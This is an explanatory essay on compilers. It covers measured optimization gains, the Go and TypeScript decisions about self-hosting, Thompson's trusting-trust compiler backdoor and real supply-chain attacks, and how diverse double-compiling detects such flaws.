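Intel (2025) measured a gain of 11.34 percent between GCC 14 and GCC 15 on the floating-point programs of the same suite, at the optimization level that most people use. Most of the gain came from applying vectorization, an established technique, to more loops. GCC 12 had switched it on at this level, but because users worried about program size, it worked only on loops whose number of repetitions the compiler knew in advance and could divide evenly into groups. GCC 15 extended it to loops whose number of repetitions becomes known only when the program runs.

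The hardware site ServeTheHome compared LLVM 20 with a development version of LLVM 22, about a year's work later, on the new SPEC CPU 2026 benchmarks. The average gain was 5 percent with one copy of each program running and around 7.9 percent with all of the processor's cores busy. A few programs account for much of this gain. *The Case for Compilers* attributes almost all of the large gains on the integer benchmarks on an AMD processor to a chess program and an encryption program. The encryption program became 90 percent faster on the AMD processor and 129 percent faster on an Nvidia chip. Another program slowed by 3.1 percent.

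An average can hide this kind of unevenness. SPEC combines the scores in a suite by taking their geometric mean. If one program in a suite of ten doubles in speed and the other nine stay the same, the overall score rises by 7 percent, though someone whose own program resembles the nine will see no improvement.

| Source | Comparison | Gain per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
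| Proebsting | assumed factor of 4 in 36 years | 3.9% | 18 years |
| Scott | integer programs, optimization on and off, from 1955 | 2.8% | 25 years |
| Scott | floating-point programs, as above | 4.9% | 14 years |
| Derek Jones | GCC, 2003–2010, 32-bit integer programs | about 0.6% | 116 years |
| Derek Jones | GCC 4.0–4.5, 64-bit integer programs | about 1.4% | 50 years |
| Kapoulkine | LLVM, 2010–2020, one library | 0.9–1.8% | 40–76 years |
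| Christina | GCC 14 to 15 | 3–5% | 14–23 years |
| Intel | GCC 14 to 15, floating-point programs | 11.3% | 6 years |
| ServeTheHome | LLVM 20 to 22 | about 5% | 14 years |

The table's rows use different programs, processors and settings, and the last three cover a single year each, so they shouldn't be read as a slump after 2000 followed by a recovery. Two of those three come from companies reporting on work their own engineers contributed to. A good year for vectorization doesn't show that compilers can keep improving at that rate for 14 years. Still, the recent figures are evidence against the idea that compiled code has stopped improving.

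### Bernstein's obituary

In *The death of optimizing compilers*, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2015) argued that such gains, whatever their size, are mostly in code whose speed matters little. He imagines a program that displays a file. On an old computer, it spends 400 milliseconds opening the file, 800 displaying it and 400 cleaning up. Processors then become eight times faster, and users open bigger files. The program now takes 50 milliseconds to open the file and nearly all of the remaining 850 to display it.

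By Amdahl's law, a compiler that made the opening step instantaneous would now save less than 6 percent of the total time. Bernstein thinks most software is moving toward the same pattern, with a few hot spots that take nearly all the time and a growing mass of code whose speed hardly matters. He says experts can optimize the hot spots much better than a compiler can. In the abstract of his talk, he described general-purpose compilers as "falling farther and farther behind the actual capabilities of modern processors".

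John Regehr replied in *Compiler Optimizations are Awesome* that people who can tune code by hand are scarce and expensive, and that their code costs more to maintain. If a compiler makes everything 50 percent faster, much less code needs their attention. He also cited Daniel Berlin, a compiler engineer at Google, who had looked at data on where programs spend their time and disagreed with Bernstein. Svilen Kanev, whose team at Google collected such data across the company's machines, commented that the time was spread thinly over many functions. Another commenter objected that mature software always looks like this, because its programmers have already found and fixed the hot spots.

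Google's data make it hard to accept that optimizing compilers are dying. But Bernstein's argument may explain part of Kapoulkine's result, because experts have already tuned meshoptimizer, leaving little for a compiler to improve.

Regehr also named benefits that a speed test on old programs can't measure. Optimization makes programs smaller, which matters on cheap devices with little storage. It also lets programmers write in more convenient languages with less loss of speed. Scott reports that the computer scientist Bill Pugh similarly thought optimization research was most relevant where it helps programmers be productive. If a compiler removes the slowdown caused by a convenient new feature, programmers may start using the feature, and their programs will run no faster than before.

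### Why have the gains been small?

A compiler has to preserve what a program computes, so some improvements will always be beyond it. One of Bernstein's examples is the cipher ChaCha20, used with a companion method for detecting tampering. The web company CloudFlare reported in 2015 that the pair ran three times as fast on mobile devices as the established alternative. No compiler could have made the switch by itself, because the two ciphers produce different encrypted messages. For any fixed program and processor, there must also be a fastest possible binary, which no compiler can improve on.

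Compilers do not seem to have reached that ceiling, at least for many programs. Liu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *The Unseen Delta*, compiled 54 programs with GCC 15.1 and Clang 20.1 at the same optimization level. The two versions differed in speed by more than 5 percent for 27 of the programs and by more than 10 percent for 16. Clang's version was faster for 14 of the 27 and GCC's for 13, so each compiler missed improvements that were available to it. The largest difference was in a simulation of spreading heat, where GCC's version needed about a fifth as many processor cycles as Clang's.

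The average missed improvement is modest. If differences below 5 percent count as ties, someone who always picked the faster binary would gain about 4.5 percent over using GCC alone and about 9 percent over using Clang alone. At Proebsting's rate, that is one to two years of progress. These figures are only a lower limit on the possible improvement, because both compilers may miss the same optimizations. In the comments on Regehr's post, a reader named Anton reported that rewriting an example from a 1982 book on efficient programming, as the book advised, made it 2.7 times as fast as GCC's best optimization of the original. He and others then doubled that speed in assembly language.

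Lopes and Regehr argue that compilers don't have time to search for the best binary, which is a better explanation than a ceiling. For many of the problems involved, the work needed to find a perfect answer grows impractically fast as programs get larger. Optimizations can also create or destroy opportunities for one another, so their order matters, and a compiler can't try every order. Kapoulkine's timings fit this explanation well, since LLVM's optimizer ran more than twice as long for its extra 10 to 20 percent.

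Users also leave some available speed unused. In *SPEC CPU 2026 Workload Analysis (FP Rate)* (2026), a physics simulation compiled with GCC 14 took 103.4 seconds, but less than 84 when GCC could use every instruction the processor supported. That one setting improved speed more than ten years of LLVM development did in Kapoulkine's typical case. Most distributed software does without it because, as Liu and Wang's team explain, a program compiled this way may not run on older processors.

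Another plausible explanation is that programmers found the easy optimizations first. Some of the techniques that Scott found even in "unoptimized" code date from the first decade of the field, and Derek Jones assumed in his analysis of GCC that the important optimizations came early and later ones added less. The rates of improvement for GCC and LLVM between 2003 and 2020 were also low compared with Scott's long-run averages. But Scott's method differs too much from those used to measure GCC and LLVM for the comparison to be strong evidence, and the gains since 2024 don't fit a smooth decline.

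Any single rate of improvement for compiled code depends heavily on which programs are used to measure it. Old or hand-tuned programs make progress look too slow, while others make it look far too fast. In *CPU DB*, Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues (2012) describe a SPEC program called Libquantum that spends most of its time in one small loop. Its score rose 18-fold on unchanged hardware once compiler developers had worked out how to optimize that loop. Henning recalls benchmarks from the 1980s whose calculations served no purpose. Compilers removed the calculations, and two of the programs finished in zero seconds.

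Compiler developers may also have spent their time on work other than optimization. Lopes and Regehr mention fixing bugs, supporting new language features and processors, and protecting programs against Spectre and Meltdown, two security flaws in processors. Christina's account of GCC 15 lists new processor models, number formats and instruction sets alongside the optimizations. Such work helps users, but it doesn't make an old program faster on an old machine. It can't be the whole explanation for LLVM, though. Optimized compilation slowed much more than unoptimized compilation between 2010 and 2020, which would be unlikely if developers had neglected optimization.

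The measurements therefore rule out a general ceiling and show that benchmarks matter a great deal. They can't show whether easy ideas ran out or people moved to other work, because either would produce the same slow rise in speed. Telling these apart would require knowing how many people worked on optimization each year. If that number rose while the yearly gain fell, each person was finding less, whereas a fall in both would mean that people had moved to other work.

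There are far fewer public figures for the effort put into compiler optimization than for the speed gained. Regehr guessed that a few thousand people work actively on it, but he didn't say how that number has changed. Lopes and Regehr note that researchers have written very little about the economics of the subject. In 2018, they report, the part of LLVM that replaces small wasteful patterns with better ones had 30,000 lines of C++, while the similar part of LuaJIT, a much smaller compiler, had 2,300 lines. These sizes suggest how much work goes into a mature optimizer, but without earlier counts nobody can calculate how much speed each doubling of effort has added.

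## Does building a tool in its own language speed up its development?

Writing a compiler in its own language can make the compiler easier to work on, but doesn't in itself make it improve faster. The developers of Go, a programming language from Google, moved their compiler from C to Go in 2015 and accepted that builds would take about twice as long. The developers of TypeScript, Microsoft's extension of JavaScript, moved away from self-hosting. After years with a compiler written in TypeScript, they replaced it with one written in Go that is about ten times as fast.

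### The claimed benefits

Developers who write a compiler in its own language become users of that language and run into its flaws. InfoQ's *Google Aims at Bootstrapping Go 1.5* (2015) lists this test of the language first among the advantages of bootstrapping. Go's move to a compiler written in Go gives the claim some support. According to the Go 1.5 release notes, translating the compiler uncovered a number of unknown bugs, which the developers then fixed. The translated compiler was also slow, and Rob Pike's *Go in Go* (2015) lists better escape analysis among the remedies. Escape analysis tells a compiler which values a function can discard when it finishes, so improving it can speed up other Go programs too.

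Pike, one of Go's designers, said that the team had "more pragmatic motives" than proving the language's worth. Developers can also use their own tool without self-hosting it. For example, the team at Microsoft that develops Visual Studio Code, a code editor with about 1.5 million lines of source code, tried early versions of the new TypeScript compiler in daily work.

A self-hosting project also needs only one language. *Go 1.3+ Compiler Overhaul* (Cox, 2013), the plan for moving the compiler from C to Go, points out that anyone working on a Go compiler has to understand Go well, and that writing it in C means they have to know C too. Pike hoped that dropping C would encourage more people to contribute. The argument is sensible, but neither Cox nor Pike gave figures for contributors before or after the move. A note added to the plan in 2023 says that later work on the compiler had confirmed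 the expected benefits, but this is the project's own assessment and includes no measurements.

Cox's other reasons for choosing Go over C apply to almost any program and have little to do with self-hosting. He thought Go code was easier to get right, debug, test and run in parallel, and more fun to write. TypeScript's developers later chose Go for a compiler that translates TypeScript.

The remaining benefit is that a self-hosting compiler itself runs faster when its developers improve its back end, the part that generates machine code. Go 1.21 is a small, clear example. Its developers built the compiler with profile-guided optimization, which they had just added to Go. Build speed improved by up to 6 percent, mostly because of this change, according to Go's release notes. The Go Blog put the gain at 2 to 4 percent.

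The effect can be larger when the old back end was poor. *Go 1.8 toolchain improvements* (Cheney, 2016) measured the effect of extending Go's new back end to 64-bit Arm processors. Recompiling alone cut the running time of a test program that parses Go source code, as compilers also do, by 25 percent. On Intel processors, which had received the new back end one release earlier, the program's running time hardly changed.

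But a compiler written in another language gets the same kind of gain whenever somebody improves that language's compiler, without any work by its own developers. A better back end may also take longer to run, as it did in LLVM. Go's new back end initially doubled compilation time because its developers had concentrated on making it correct and complete, according to *Go 1.7 planning*, a message to the project's mailing list.

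### Go gives up C

Go's developers started in C because Go did not exist yet, and they stayed with C while Go kept changing in ways that broke older programs. By 2013 Go was stable. The compiler had grown to more than 60,000 lines of C, and Cox estimated that people had put about ten years of labor into it. To keep that work, he wrote a program to translate the C code into Go. The developers ran the translated compiler, compared the code it generated with the original's, and corrected the translator until the two outputs matched bit for bit.

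The first Go translation of the compiler ran about ten times slower than the C original. Code that follows C habits often makes poor Go. Go programs also spend time on garbage collection, which automatically recovers memory a program has finished with, whereas the C version had mostly never freed its memory. The developers profiled the compiler, which Pike said they had never done before, and recovered most of the lost speed. Removing a single argument from a library for printing debugging messages made the compiler 15 percent faster.

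When Go 1.5 came out in August 2015, builds still took about twice as long as before, which bothered some users. The developer Menno Smits wrote that he sometimes went back to Go 1.4 when he needed to change and test code quickly (message reproduced in Hudson-Doyle, 2016, *nice things coming in Go 1.7*).

Go's compile times took years to recover. During work on Go 1.7, Cheney found that jujud, a large program, took about 2.2 times as long to build as with Go 1.4.3 (*Go 1.7 toolchain improvements*). By May 2016 the build took 58 percent longer than with Go 1.4.3, according to the mailing-list exchange *Go 1.7 freeze begins* (2016). Cheney expected Go 1.8 to cut compile times by another 15 percent on average. If jujud improved by that much, it would still take about a third longer to build than with the old compiler, which was written in C.

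These figures overstate the slowdown from the move to Go, since they also include the slower new back end. The linker is a fairer test of the language. The developers had also translated it from C, and by the spring of 2016 it was 10 to 30 percent faster than the C version on programs of any size. Go was evidently fast enough for this kind of work once people had spent time on the code.

The project's clearest gain came from the runtime, the code that manages memory and scheduling while a Go program runs. The runtime was also mostly in C, and the team had to maintain its own C compiler just to build it. Pike considered getting rid of that C compiler more important than converting the Go compiler. A garbage collector must identify which values in memory are addresses of other values, and C doesn't reliably record this. Pike said several of the team's changes to memory management were "all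 but impossible in C". Go 1.5 also introduced a new garbage collector that almost always paused programs for less than 10 milliseconds.

Moving the compiler from C to Go probably helped Go's developers make some improvements sooner. Pike also predicted that the new back end would be much easier to write in Go than in C. It arrived one year after the move, but nobody knows how long the same people would have taken to write it in C.

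Builds sometimes got slower after that. Ben Hoyt (2021), in *Compiler speed and data-driven design*, found that a large project took 6 percent longer to build with a test version of Go 1.18, which added generics, a major language feature. In the same discussion, Pike said that the compiler had slowed down significantly since the early days. He thought Go seemed fast mainly because its designers had arranged for builds to read fewer files and do less repeated work, a decision unrelated to the language the compiler is written in. Martí (2023), in *make.bash slower in master*, reported that the time to build Go itself had risen from about 60 seconds to 80, and guessed that profile-guided optimization was the cause.

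Go remains self-hosting in 2026. The release notes for version 1.27, which came out on August 19, list no change in build speed. They describe faster memory allocation, which Go's developers expect to speed up programs that allocate a lot of memory by about 1 percent. The compiler may gain a little from this because it is also written in Go.

### TypeScript gives up TypeScript

TypeScript lets programmers state what type of value, such as a number or text, each part of a JavaScript program should contain. Its compiler checks that the types fit together and then produces ordinary JavaScript. The old compiler was written in TypeScript, so it ran as JavaScript too. Self-hosting therefore made its speed depend on JavaScript's, and improving the compiler's output could not change that.

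In March 2025 Anders Hejlsberg, TypeScript's lead architect, announced the new compiler in Microsoft's *A 10x Faster TypeScript*. He wrote that the old one often couldn't keep up with the largest projects, so their developers had to choose between an editor that started reasonably quickly and a complete view of their code. An early version of the new compiler checked Visual Studio Code's code in 7.5 seconds, compared with 77.8 for the old one. Across six projects it was 9 to 13.5 times as fast.

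The developers chose Go largely because it let them keep the old program's structure. In a comment quoted by Willison (2025), Ryan Cavanaugh of the TypeScript team said that ordinary Go code strongly resembles the original code, so they could carry changes between the two versions. A language that required them to rethink memory management would have suited a complete rewrite better. Many programmers had expected Microsoft to use its own language, C#. According to DevClass' *TypeScript compiler ported to native code, C# faithful ask why Go*, Hejlsberg answered that C# is heavily object-oriented, whereas Go, like the old compiler, is built around functions and data structures.

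Microsoft's *Announcing TypeScript 7.0 RC* (2026) attributes the speedup to Go compiling to machine code and to the new compiler's ability to run several of its parts at once on the same memory. Microsoft released the finished version on July 8, 2026, and published timings in *Announcing TypeScript 7.0* (2026). The compiler uses four workers to check types by default, and users with bigger machines can raise that number.

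| Project | TypeScript 6 | TypeScript 7, four workers | TypeScript 7, eight workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Studio Code | 125.7 s | 10.6 s | 7.51 s |
| Sentry | 139.8 s | 15.7 s | 12.08 s |
| Bluesky | 24.3 s | 2.8 s | 2.01 s |
| Playwright | 12.8 s | 1.47 s | 1.16 s |
| tldraw | 11.2 s | 1.46 s | 1.06 s |

With four workers, the new compiler is 7.7 to 11.9 times as fast as the old one. Microsoft also reports over 60 percent fewer crashes in the part that serves code editors. Memory use fell by only 6 to 26 percent, though Hejlsberg's early tests had suggested it would roughly halve.

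The port was the team's main focus for more than a year, and new features had to wait. Version 7.0 also came without an interface that lets other programs use the compiler. Tools for web frameworks such as Vue and Svelte depend on such an interface, so their users had to stay with version 6 until Microsoft supplied a replacement, which it planned for version 7.1. Anyone who wants to work on the TypeScript compiler now has to know Go.

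### What is a faster compiler worth?

Even a tenfold speedup may do little for a developer's total output, because compiling is only part of the job. Amdahl's law gives the size of the effect. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose builds take 10 percent of a developer's time and the compiler becomes ten times as fast. Then p is 0.1, s is 10, and the result is 1/(0.9 + 0.01), or about 1.10, so the developer gets about 10 percent more done. A compiler that took no time would raise this only to 11 percent, since 1/0.9 is about 1.11.

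The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much Go's slower builds reduce developers' output. When builds take twice as long, s is 0.5 and the result is 1/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.91, a 9 percent drop. The compiler's own developers would make up for this loss if the move to Go made the other 90 percent of their work 12.5 percent faster, which seems achievable if Go is easier to write and debug than C. Go's users at first only had longer waits for their builds. They would benefit only if the compiler's developers used the easier language to improve the compiler.

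The 10 percent is an assumption, and the true share varies a lot. Engineers at the messaging company Slack told Microsoft that TypeScript 7 cut type-checking time on their servers by five-sixths, from about 7.5 minutes to 1.25. Changes spent 40 percent less time in the merge queue, where they wait for final checks before joining the main code. If nothing else changed, type-checking must have taken up about 48 percent of the queue time before the upgrade, since five-sixths of 48 percent is 40 percent.

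Amdahl's law also assumes that people keep doing the same work, but Slack's engineers changed how they worked. TypeScript had been so slow in their editors that they usually left full checks to the servers, and the new version let them check their code on their own machines again. Finding a mistake right away may save more time than the shorter wait does. However, a developer who does something useful during a long build gains less from a shorter one.

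Microsoft did not expect the faster compiler to bring more frequent releases. With the port finished, it planned to publish new versions of TypeScript every three to four months, about as often as before, though each release might contain more changes.

### What self-hosting leaves to people

The developers of a self-hosting compiler still choose its goals, and self-hosting can help or hinder them. Pike called simplicity the overriding consideration for Go, and making the compiler self-hosting helped by removing a language from the project. TypeScript's developers wanted speed on large projects and had to give up self-hosting to get it. Having a tool build its own successor is a design choice with drawbacks, and whether it helps depends on how well the tool's language suits writing the tool.

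People also had to invent the improvements, though AI agents have since begun to write compilers too. Type-checking is hard to divide among several workers because most files rely on the same information, and the order in which the compiler checks them occasionally affects the result. TypeScript's developers chose to use a fixed number of workers and always divide the files among them in the same way, so that the same number of workers gives the same results every time. Each worker builds its own view of the program, which means they repeat some work. Repeatedly recompiling the old compiler would not have produced this design.

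Judging the translated Go compiler was easy to automate because its output had to match the C version's exactly. That check no longer sufficed for the new back end, which was meant to produce different, better code. Its developers had to decide how much extra compilation time that code was worth. In May 2016, when building jujud still took 58 percent longer than with the old C compiler, Cox wrote that he was sorry not to have got closer but thrilled with the progress, and told the team to stop optimizing and get the release ready.

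## How can a flaw survive in a compiler whose source code is clean?

A flaw can survive in a self-hosting compiler if the compiler's binary copies it into every new binary it builds. Cleaning the source code doesn't remove the flaw, because the flawed binary still compiles the clean source. Ken Thompson built a compiler that did this on purpose in the mid-1970s. Programmers call the method a trusting-trust attack, after the title of the lecture in which he described it.

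### Information that only the binary holds

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) begins with a harmless example. Text in a C program sometimes needs characters that have no visible form, such as the one that starts a new line. Programmers write such a character as a backslash followed by a letter, and the compiler replaces the pair with the character's number. The pair for a new line is backslash-n, which becomes 10.

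The compiler needs a rule for making this replacement. Because the compiler's own source is also in C, the rule can use the same notation and be written, in effect, as "for backslash-n, produce backslash-n". This seemingly circular rule works because the older binary that compiles it already contains the number 10 and writes it into the new binary.

Somebody has to supply each character's number once. Thompson described adding backslash-v, which stands for the vertical tab character. The existing compiler has no number for it and rejects any source that uses it, so the programmer looks up the number, 11, types it into the compiler's source and compiles. The new binary accepts backslash-v, so the programmer can now replace the 11 in the source with backslash-v. From then on, each binary passes the number to the next, although it no longer appears in the source. Thompson called this "as close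 to a 'learning' program as I have seen".

A mistake could pass down the same way. Suppose the programmer misread the chart and typed 12, the number for a page break. After the second edit the source would look correct, but every later binary would still produce 12. Two people could build the same source and get compilers that behave differently if they started from different binaries.

### From Multics to Bell Labs

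The idea of hiding something harmful in this way came from the US Air Force. In *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis*, Karger and Schell (1974) examined Multics, an operating system that many people could use at once. They covered several subjects, including trap doors, which are hidden changes that let an intruder back into a system. A trap door added to a program's binary leaves no trace in the source, but it disappears when somebody recompiles the program. One added to the source survives recompiling, but anyone who reads the source may spot it.

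A trap door can survive in a compiler without appearing in its source code. Most of the core of Multics was written in PL/I, and so was the PL/I compiler. Karger and Schell pointed out that an altered compiler could add a trap door whenever it compiled part of the core, and could reinsert its own alteration whenever it compiled itself. They thought this would cost perhaps five times as much as the simpler attacks they had priced, and that a foreign agent would consider even several hundred times as much a nominal sum. They added that an altered assembler would work just as well.

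Their warning undermined the obvious defense of recompiling everything. Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, recalled that the Pentagon's contract for Multics required Honeywell to hand over the source code so that the Air Force could rebuild the system for itself.

They only suggested the compiler trap door, but they did plant a simpler one in the copy of Multics that developers used at MIT. They had made it harmless and wanted to see whether anyone would notice. Honeywell shipped the trap door to the Pentagon. Although the 1974 report hinted at it, nobody found it for about another year, until it returned an odd error while General Motors was auditing the security of its own Multics system.

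Thompson read the Air Force report and turned the suggestion into a working program, which he described in his Turing Award lecture in October 1983. By then he could no longer identify his source, so in the published version he credited an "Unknown Air Force Document" and asked readers for the reference. Karger and Schell gave him a copy, and he corrected the citation in a reprint.

Thompson targeted the program that checks passwords when people log in to Unix. When the altered compiler compiled the login program, it added a secret password that would work for any user's account. When it compiled the C compiler, it added the code that made both alterations. This second step uses the same technique as a program that prints an exact copy of its own text, a puzzle Thompson had enjoyed in college. Once the altered binary was in place, he could restore the original source, and the binary would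 still add the alterations to every compiler it built from that source.

Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people from code they have no reason to trust. He used the C compiler as an example, but he could have used an assembler or a processor's microcode. He thought such flaws would be harder to find the closer they were to the hardware.

### The original program

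Thompson kept the program, and at a conference in March 2023 he said that nobody had ever asked him for it. Russ Cox, who had planned Go's move away from C, saw the video that September and asked for it. He published the program with a commentary in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (Cox, 2023). The program has 99 lines, plus a 20-line script that prepares it for use, and Cox at first could not believe that so little code was enough. From the dates on the files and the version of Unix the program needs, he worked out that Thompson finished it between June 1974 and June 1975.

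The program was already public, though nobody had noticed it. Cox (2023), in *trusting trust code*, a message to a Unix history mailing list, pointed out that it was on one of Dennis Ritchie's old tapes, which an archive had posted that summer.

Thompson had also tried the program on his colleagues. He got Bell Labs' PWB group, another team working with Unix, to copy the altered compiler, and in time the group's login program acquired the secret password. The group realized something was wrong because the compiler grew each time it compiled itself, due to a bug in Thompson's program that added an unnecessary zero to its stored text. The group eventually broke the copying mechanism and ended up with a clean compiler, though Thompson says they never found the cause of the problem.

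According to a long-standing rumor, the altered login program escaped to BBN, a company outside Bell Labs, where somebody used it to log in late at night as "kt". Thompson told Cox that it could not have reached BBN. The code also counts against the rumor, because the secret password works only for existing accounts. The various tellings disagree on minor details and rest largely on the memories of people who were there. But according to Cox, they all agree that the altered compiler got no further than the PWB group.

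### One source, two fixed points

The surviving version of the program doesn't have the bug that exposed it. Cox ran it in a simulator of the Unix of the time and compiled the same clean source file with an ordinary compiler and an altered one. The ordinary compiler produced a 10,724-byte binary, and the altered compiler produced a 12,918-byte one. The larger binary differed from the altered compiler itself only in a stored file name. After one more round of compilation, successive binaries were identical.

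This is the same agreement that GCC's build system looks for between stages 2 and 3. The argument that those stages should match began by assuming that the old compiler translates the source correctly. An altered compiler violates the assumption, yet the stages match anyway. Write S for the clean source, G for the good binary and E for the altered one. Then:

G(S) = G and E(S) = E.

The same source code produces the clean compiler binary when compiled with the clean binary, and the flawed one when compiled with the flawed binary. Comparing successive builds could have exposed Thompson's earlier version only because it copied itself imperfectly. When a flaw copies itself exactly, the builds match and the comparison doesn't detect it.

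Repeated self-compilation therefore preserves whatever reproduces itself, whether that is the correct number for a vertical tab or a secret password. Inspecting the source can't show what the binary does, because the same source can produce a binary with or without the flaw. Reading the binary could show this, but that is slow and difficult. Another check, called diverse double-compiling (DDC), uses a second compiler with a separate history.

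### Honest mistakes

Accidental flaws seldom copy themselves this well. Suppose an old compiler has a bug that makes some programs divide numbers wrongly. Stage 1 may divide wrongly, but it translates by the new source's rules, so stage 2 will be clean unless the bad division causes an error in the translation. In the message *old intentional gcc bug?* to GCC's mailing list, DaveK (2007) described removing the first compiler's influence as the whole point of bootstrapping. He allowed an exception for a bug so bad that stage 1 miscompiles stage 2.

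Even a bug that reaches stage 2 may not spread to later compilers. To last, it has to make each compiler put the same bug into the next one. Many bugs would instead make the compiler crash or produce programs that plainly don't work. The mistyped number for the vertical tab would last, because the rule that uses the number also passes it on. Anyone who tested a vertical tab would find that mistake, but ordinary testing is very unlikely to include Thompson's secret password.

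Developers have reported accidental faults that passed from a compiler into the next one it built. In *miscompiles gengtype of HEAD as bootstrap compiler* (June 2004), the GCC developer rguenth reported that GCC 3.3 mistranslated a helper program needed to build its successor. Another developer couldn't reproduce the problem, but rguenth replied that it was still happening.

In 2009, Taylor Campbell tested his work on MIT Scheme, a compiler for a dialect of LISP, by building the compiler twice in a row. He thought this would be enough, but the test missed a fault, which he attributed to the older binary he had started from. Hanson (2009), in *compiler bug*, replied that he had started a build from a binary made that January, and that its second round was going well. Hanson wondered whether something was wrong with his current binary, and how that could have happened. His message doesn't give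 the cause, but it shows why a test that starts from one binary may miss a fault that appears with another.

Both reports are evidence that an old binary can spoil a new build. This is a weaker and more ordinary problem than the one Thompson demonstrated, since neither group of developers described a fault that reproduced itself indefinitely.

### Attacks on real build tools

Cox remarked that nobody needs Thompson's method, because there are far easier ways to get bad code into software that other people install. Three large attacks discovered between 2009 and 2020 mostly support his point. All three put unwanted code into programs whose developers had clean source, but only Induc, a virus discovered in 2009, spread by copying itself.

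The Induc virus infected programs made with Delphi, a programming system based on Pascal. When someone ran an infected program, the virus looked for Delphi on the computer and altered a standard library that Delphi builds into the programs it compiles. The developer's next program then carried the virus to other people, some of whom had Delphi too. Schouwenberg (2009), in *How clean is clean?*, called Thompson's attack similar but slightly more complex. Induc altered a library rather than the compiler, and it spread without Delphi having to compile itself.

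A Russian programmer, Aleksandr Alekseev, identified the virus on August 12, 2009. By then it had infected popular programs, including a media player and a messaging program. According to Securelist's *A short history of Induc*, from the antivirus company Kaspersky, it had also infected programs for stealing bank details, whose creators had evidently compiled them with an infected copy of Delphi. Schouwenberg noted that the virus's code was usually easy to see in an infected file. He thought antivirus companies had missed it because they process huge numbers of files automatically and Induc did nothing on a machine without Delphi.

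The original Induc did no harm beyond copying itself, and Securelist doubted that criminals would take up the technique. But two years later, *Win32/Induc.C* (Lipovský, 2011) described a new variant that downloaded other malicious software, including a program that stole passwords.

The XcodeGhost malware, which Chinese developers disclosed in September 2015, came from altered copies of Xcode, Apple's tool for building apps. The official download was nearly 3 gigabytes and could be very slow in China, so some developers got Xcode elsewhere. Palo Alto Networks' *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps* traced the altered copies to links posted on developers' forums. These copies inserted code into each app to collect information about the user's device, and infected apps passed Apple's review. The code did not spread to other copies of Xcode, so a developer could remove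 it by installing Apple's own version and rebuilding the app.

In the attack on SolarWinds, a Texas software company, the compiler worked correctly but received an altered source file. Intruders broke into the system that built Orion, the company's network-monitoring program. According to CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, they installed a tool that replaced one source file with a doctored version when a build began and restored the original afterward. SolarWinds' *An investigative update of the cyberattack* reported that the intruders had not changed the company's stored source code, so a review of that code would have found nothing.

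The US government attributed the attack to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, but Russia denied involvement. The intruders may have been inside SolarWinds' network since January 2019, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the US Government Accountability Office. The attack became known in December 2020, after the security company FireEye detected a break-in on its own systems.

The table compares how far the three attacks reached and how long they went unnoticed. Securelist estimated that Induc went unnoticed for about a year, but the antivirus company ESET, which supplied the number of samples, thought the virus had probably appeared only in April 2009. Vice's *The Fortnite Trial Is Exposing Details About the Biggest iPhone Hack* reports the figures for XcodeGhost's reach, which come from internal Apple emails that a lawsuit made public. Stubbs and Satter reported for Reuters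 how long the SolarWinds attack went unnoticed.

| Attack | Copied itself? | Reach | Time unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induc | Yes, through compiled programs | Over 30,000 different infected samples in 24 hours | About 4 months to a year |
| XcodeGhost | No | 128 million customers, more than 2,500 apps | About 6 months |
| SolarWinds | No | Up to 18,000 customers downloaded it, fewer than 100 hacked | Almost 9 months |

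The counts measure different things, so they can't show which attack was larger. They do show that an attack can reach many people without copying itself if it gets into a popular enough tool or product. Self-copying matters more for the repair. SolarWinds could remove the added code by rebuilding Orion on a clean system, but rebuilding Thompson's compiler from clean source would reproduce the flaw unless somebody started with a compiler binary that had never had it.

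## How can such a flaw be found?

A programmer can find such a flaw by rebuilding the suspect compiler using an unrelated one, then checking whether the result matches the suspect binary bit for bit. The security researcher David A. Wheeler named this check diverse double-compiling (DDC). He first demonstrated it 22 years after Thompson's lecture, in 2005, and formally proved that it works in his doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009). Programmers also reduce the risk by making builds repeatable, starting from a binary small enough to read, or proving a compiler correct.

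### Compiling the source twice

The clean source S of Thompson's compiler has two fixed points, the good binary G and the altered binary E, so rebuilding S with the suspect binary can't reveal which of them it is. DDC brings in another compiler, T, which has a separate history and can also compile S. For a compiler that normally builds itself, the check has three steps:

1. Compile S with T to get a new compiler, D₁.
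2. Compile S again with D₁ to get D₂.
3. Compare D₂ with the suspect binary, bit for bit.

D₁ will almost certainly differ from the suspect binary even if nobody has tampered with anything, because T has its own way of choosing instructions. But D₁ and G both behave as S prescribes, so by the same argument as in GCC's three-stage build, they must produce the same binary from S:

D₂ = D₁(S) = G(S) = G.

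If the suspect binary is G, it matches D₂ exactly. If it is E, the comparison fails.

Wheeler illustrates the point with a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two C compilers will turn it into different binaries, but both binaries must print 4. The same reasoning applies to a compiler, whose output is another binary.

GCC's stages all descend from one starting binary. Diverse double-compiling (DDC) starts from a different compiler and checks whether the build reaches the same fixed point.

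When Schneier (2006) described the method on his security blog, in *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, many readers missed the second compilation and objected that different compilers never produce identical binaries. One of them, Jim Hyslop, wrote that Wheeler's whole logic failed for this reason. Eleven minutes later, after reading another commenter's summary of the steps, he agreed that the method worked.

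Before DDC, Wheeler recommends a simpler test, compiling S with the suspect binary and checking whether the output matches that binary. Both G and E pass, so this test can't find the flaw. But if a binary fails, the tester has the wrong source, settings or tools, and DDC would fail for the same reason. Wheeler compares the test to the control in an experiment.

Some compilers are built by a different compiler, called the parent, which may be an older version of the same compiler. In that case, the tester uses T to compile the parent's source, then uses the resulting compiler to compile S. Anyone who wants to rule out malicious code has to read both sources. Wheeler's 2005 paper covered only compilers that build themselves, and his dissertation extended the method to those with a different parent.

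### What the check assumes

The compiler that S describes has to be deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. It may use random numbers if the tester can fix the starting value. T doesn't have to be deterministic, because only the behaviour of D₁ matters, not its exact bits.

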